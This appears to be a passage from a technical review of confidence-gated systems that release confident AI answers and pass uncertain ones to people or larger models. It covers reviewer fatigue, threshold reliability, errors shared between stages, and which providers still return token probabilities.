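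The mix of deferred cases also affects how well people judge them. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, showed that deferral methods pick out a disproportionate share of cases from rare classes. On a set of chest X-rays, three methods deferred about 10% of all cases but between 38% and 48% of those in the rarer class. The researchers then had 226 people sort 150 deferred images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. People recognized 72% of the smooth galaxies when half of the images were smooth, but only 62% when 90% were.

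The likely reason is that people expect a mixture of answers. After a long run of identical ones, they doubt themselves and switch, often wrongly. The participants were not astronomers and got no feedback, so the size of the effect may not carry over to pharmacists. Still, the effect means h is not a fixed property of the reviewer. Moving the threshold changes the mix of deferred cases, which may change how well people judge them.

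### Workload and the released cases

The share of cases released can exaggerate the time saved, because deferred cases take longer. Bondi and colleagues calculated that their gate would cut human work from 302 hours a month to three. They assumed ten seconds for each of about 109,000 images to get the 302 hours. But they also estimated that an easy image takes one second. If so, looking at every image would take about 33 hours, and the gate would save 30 hours a month instead of 299, which is still nine-tenths of the work.

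The number of cases a reviewer handles also affects the quality of the reviews. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when a typical workload is 50. Its method accounts for how many cases the person has already handled. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) adds that whether to defer should depend on the length of the queue, because waiting has a downside. Both C and h in the corrected rule can therefore rise with the number of deferrals. If an update lowered the model's scores and doubled the number of deferrals overnight, the hospital would be relying on more reviews, and each would be less useful.

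None of these experiments measured how carefully people check the answers that a gate releases. Almost all of those answers are right, and Pesenti and colleagues cite studies of airport security and breast-cancer screening in which people missed more targets when targets were rare. The pharmacist who audits 100 released answers a month may miss errors for the same reason. The hospital could measure this by adding a few answers with known errors to the sample and counting how many the pharmacist finds.

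### Systems that pass on their uncertain cases

Several recent systems accept confident answers and pass the rest on, but most of them score a label instead of a written answer. Many use Jev, a commercial model TypeSafe released in September 2026. Jev receives a question with a list of options and returns a probability for each, without writing any text. Its results are relevant to the favorable case of a one-letter answer, but provide little evidence about a message to a patient.

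| Task | Score | Where uncertain cases go | Results of human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in product attributes | Average token log-probability | Larger model | None |
| Coding crash reports | Label probability | Person | Amount of review calculated |
| Annotating social-science texts | Label probability | Larger model | None |
| Sales quotes | Option-token probability | Salesperson | Not measured |
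| Judging answers | Label probability | Larger model | None |

Only the first of these evaluates a sequence score. In *Improving Cascade Routing for Structured Attribute Generation with Heterogeneous Confidence*, Mansoori, Scarinci and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model read product descriptions and fill in attributes such as size or material, a task close to extracting data from documents. They scored each answer by the average log-probability of its tokens, excluding fixed formatting, and tested the score on about 408,000 human-labeled examples.

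The score's AUROC for detecting wrong values was 0.86 for numbers, 0.78 for yes-or-no attributes, 0.74 for choices from a list and 0.72 for free text. Competition between wordings may explain why free text did worse than numbers, but it cannot explain why choices from a list also did worse, because their wording is fixed. A single threshold would mean different things for different attributes, so the researchers set a separate threshold for each type.

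The model could also answer that no value applied. It was right in 88% of those cases, but its confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones well. A threshold of about 0.90 on the geometric mean would release 75% of the right "no value" answers and 47% of the wrong ones. The small model had been fine-tuned for the task and supplied more accurate values overall than the larger model, so escalating to the larger model for review could help only on selected cases. The corrected rule therefore applies to machine reviewers as well.

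In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, Rafe and Das (2026) used Jev to code 195,857 Texas crash reports for details that the official form leaves out, such as a driver falling asleep. They checked Jev's probabilities against 2,416 human judgments. The probabilities ranked reports well but were too high, and recalibration cut the calibration error by a factor of 3.3.

Their treatment of rare events is useful for anyone worried about rare dangerous errors. If a factor appears in 1% of reports, a system that always answers "no" is 99% accurate and meets most accuracy targets without any human review. Rafe and Das therefore considered only the reports that the model flagged, and calculated what share of them a person must read for 90% of the flags to be right. The share was 0.8% for all factors together, but ranged up to 72% for individual factors. An agency that used the pooled figure for every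 factor would check far too few of the flagged reports for the difficult factors. The calculation does not cover reports that the model wrongly failed to flag.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested Jev on 15 annotation tasks, with three more as a pilot. Passing uncertain items to a larger language model was at least as accurate as using the larger model alone, at a quarter to half of the cost. But high confidence was almost uninformative when the task was to rate empathy in conversations. Only 38% of the labels with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right, against a base rate of 37%. A confidence gate would have released those labels without human review.

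In the sales system, people may be in no better position to decide than the model. Liu and Du (2026), in *LoMASA*, simulated 1,512 decisions about price quotes. The system sent 42.5% of them to a manager under fixed rules and 19.5% to a salesperson because confidence was low, and made the other 38.0% itself. About 11% of the decisions it made itself on whether to commit to a quote were wrong. Of the 49 risky cases that no fixed rule covered, the system sent 11 to the manager and 23 to the salesperson, and missed 15.

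Liu and Du did not measure how long people would take to make the deferred decisions or how often they would be right. In their simulation, the right decision depends on the next day's costs, which a salesperson cannot know either. If the model is unsure because it cannot predict those costs, the salesperson will have to guess them too.

### Errors that both stages share

Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Typed Decision Models*, audited 28 papers on Jev and similar models from the nine days after Jev's release. Escalating cases based on confidence was a recurring design, but uncertain cases mostly went to a stronger model. One security tool was designed to send some findings to people, but its evaluation did not test that step.

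The audit also found that thresholds could fail on new items. Its example comes from an early version of *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026), where thresholds that worked on one set of items did not hold on others for every stronger model. The current version tests a more careful procedure, in which Jev compares two answers and passes uncertain comparisons to GPT-6 Astra. With about 100 local labels, choosing the threshold by observed accuracy carried about a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. Using a lower confidence bound instead cut that risk to about 5%.

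On two new, harder sets of comparisons, the combined system matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy exactly, but it had to escalate 74% of the pairs to do so and saved only a quarter of the fee.

A good threshold cannot help if the second stage makes the same mistakes as the first. Tang and Zheng describe a study that compared 84 of Jev's most confident errors in grading answers with three language models' verdicts on the same items. The models gave the same wrong answer as Jev in 96% of those verdicts, so escalating the cases to them would have corrected almost none of the errors. A hospital that used another language model to audit its released answers could therefore be reassured by the two models' agreement on errors they share.

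### Who still supplies token probabilities

Of four large providers (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI), only OpenAI still returns token probabilities for any recent models, and only with reasoning switched off.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the page for its newest model, lists five levels of reasoning, from low to max, and none of them turns reasoning off. That helps to explain the rejected requests for token probabilities that do Rosario and Atef reported. OpenAI also lists "none" for GPT-5.6, so that model may still return token probabilities when it answers without reasoning. On this evidence, none of the four companies supplies token probabilities for answers that its newest models reach by reasoning.

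Access to token probabilities can also depend on the output format and the exact model. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a report on OpenAI's user forum, both models returned token probabilities for ordinary text but an empty list when the user required a fixed output format. This is a problem because a fixed format is one of the best ways to make the score useful. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user found that a request that worked on GPT-5.4 failed on GPT-5.4 mini. Operators should therefore test the exact model, format and settings they plan to use, and test them again after every update.

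Open weights do not guarantee access to token probabilities if another company runs the model. Ibrahim and Zaki tested 19 language models, including some from DeepSeek, Mistral, Meta and Alibaba, through OpenRouter, which resells access to many providers. None returned usable token probabilities. The providers' own interfaces may return probabilities that OpenRouter does not pass on, and the GPT-5.6 models in the test had reasoning switched on. The dependable way to get these probabilities is to run an open model oneself, as Liu and Du did with a 35-billion-parameter model on one desktop computer.

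A hospital might instead buy a system that shows only a final confidence score. The hospital could still grade a sample of answers and measure the error rate above a threshold. But it could not compute the score another way, check which tokens the vendor had counted, or tell whether a sudden change in scores came from the model or the formula.
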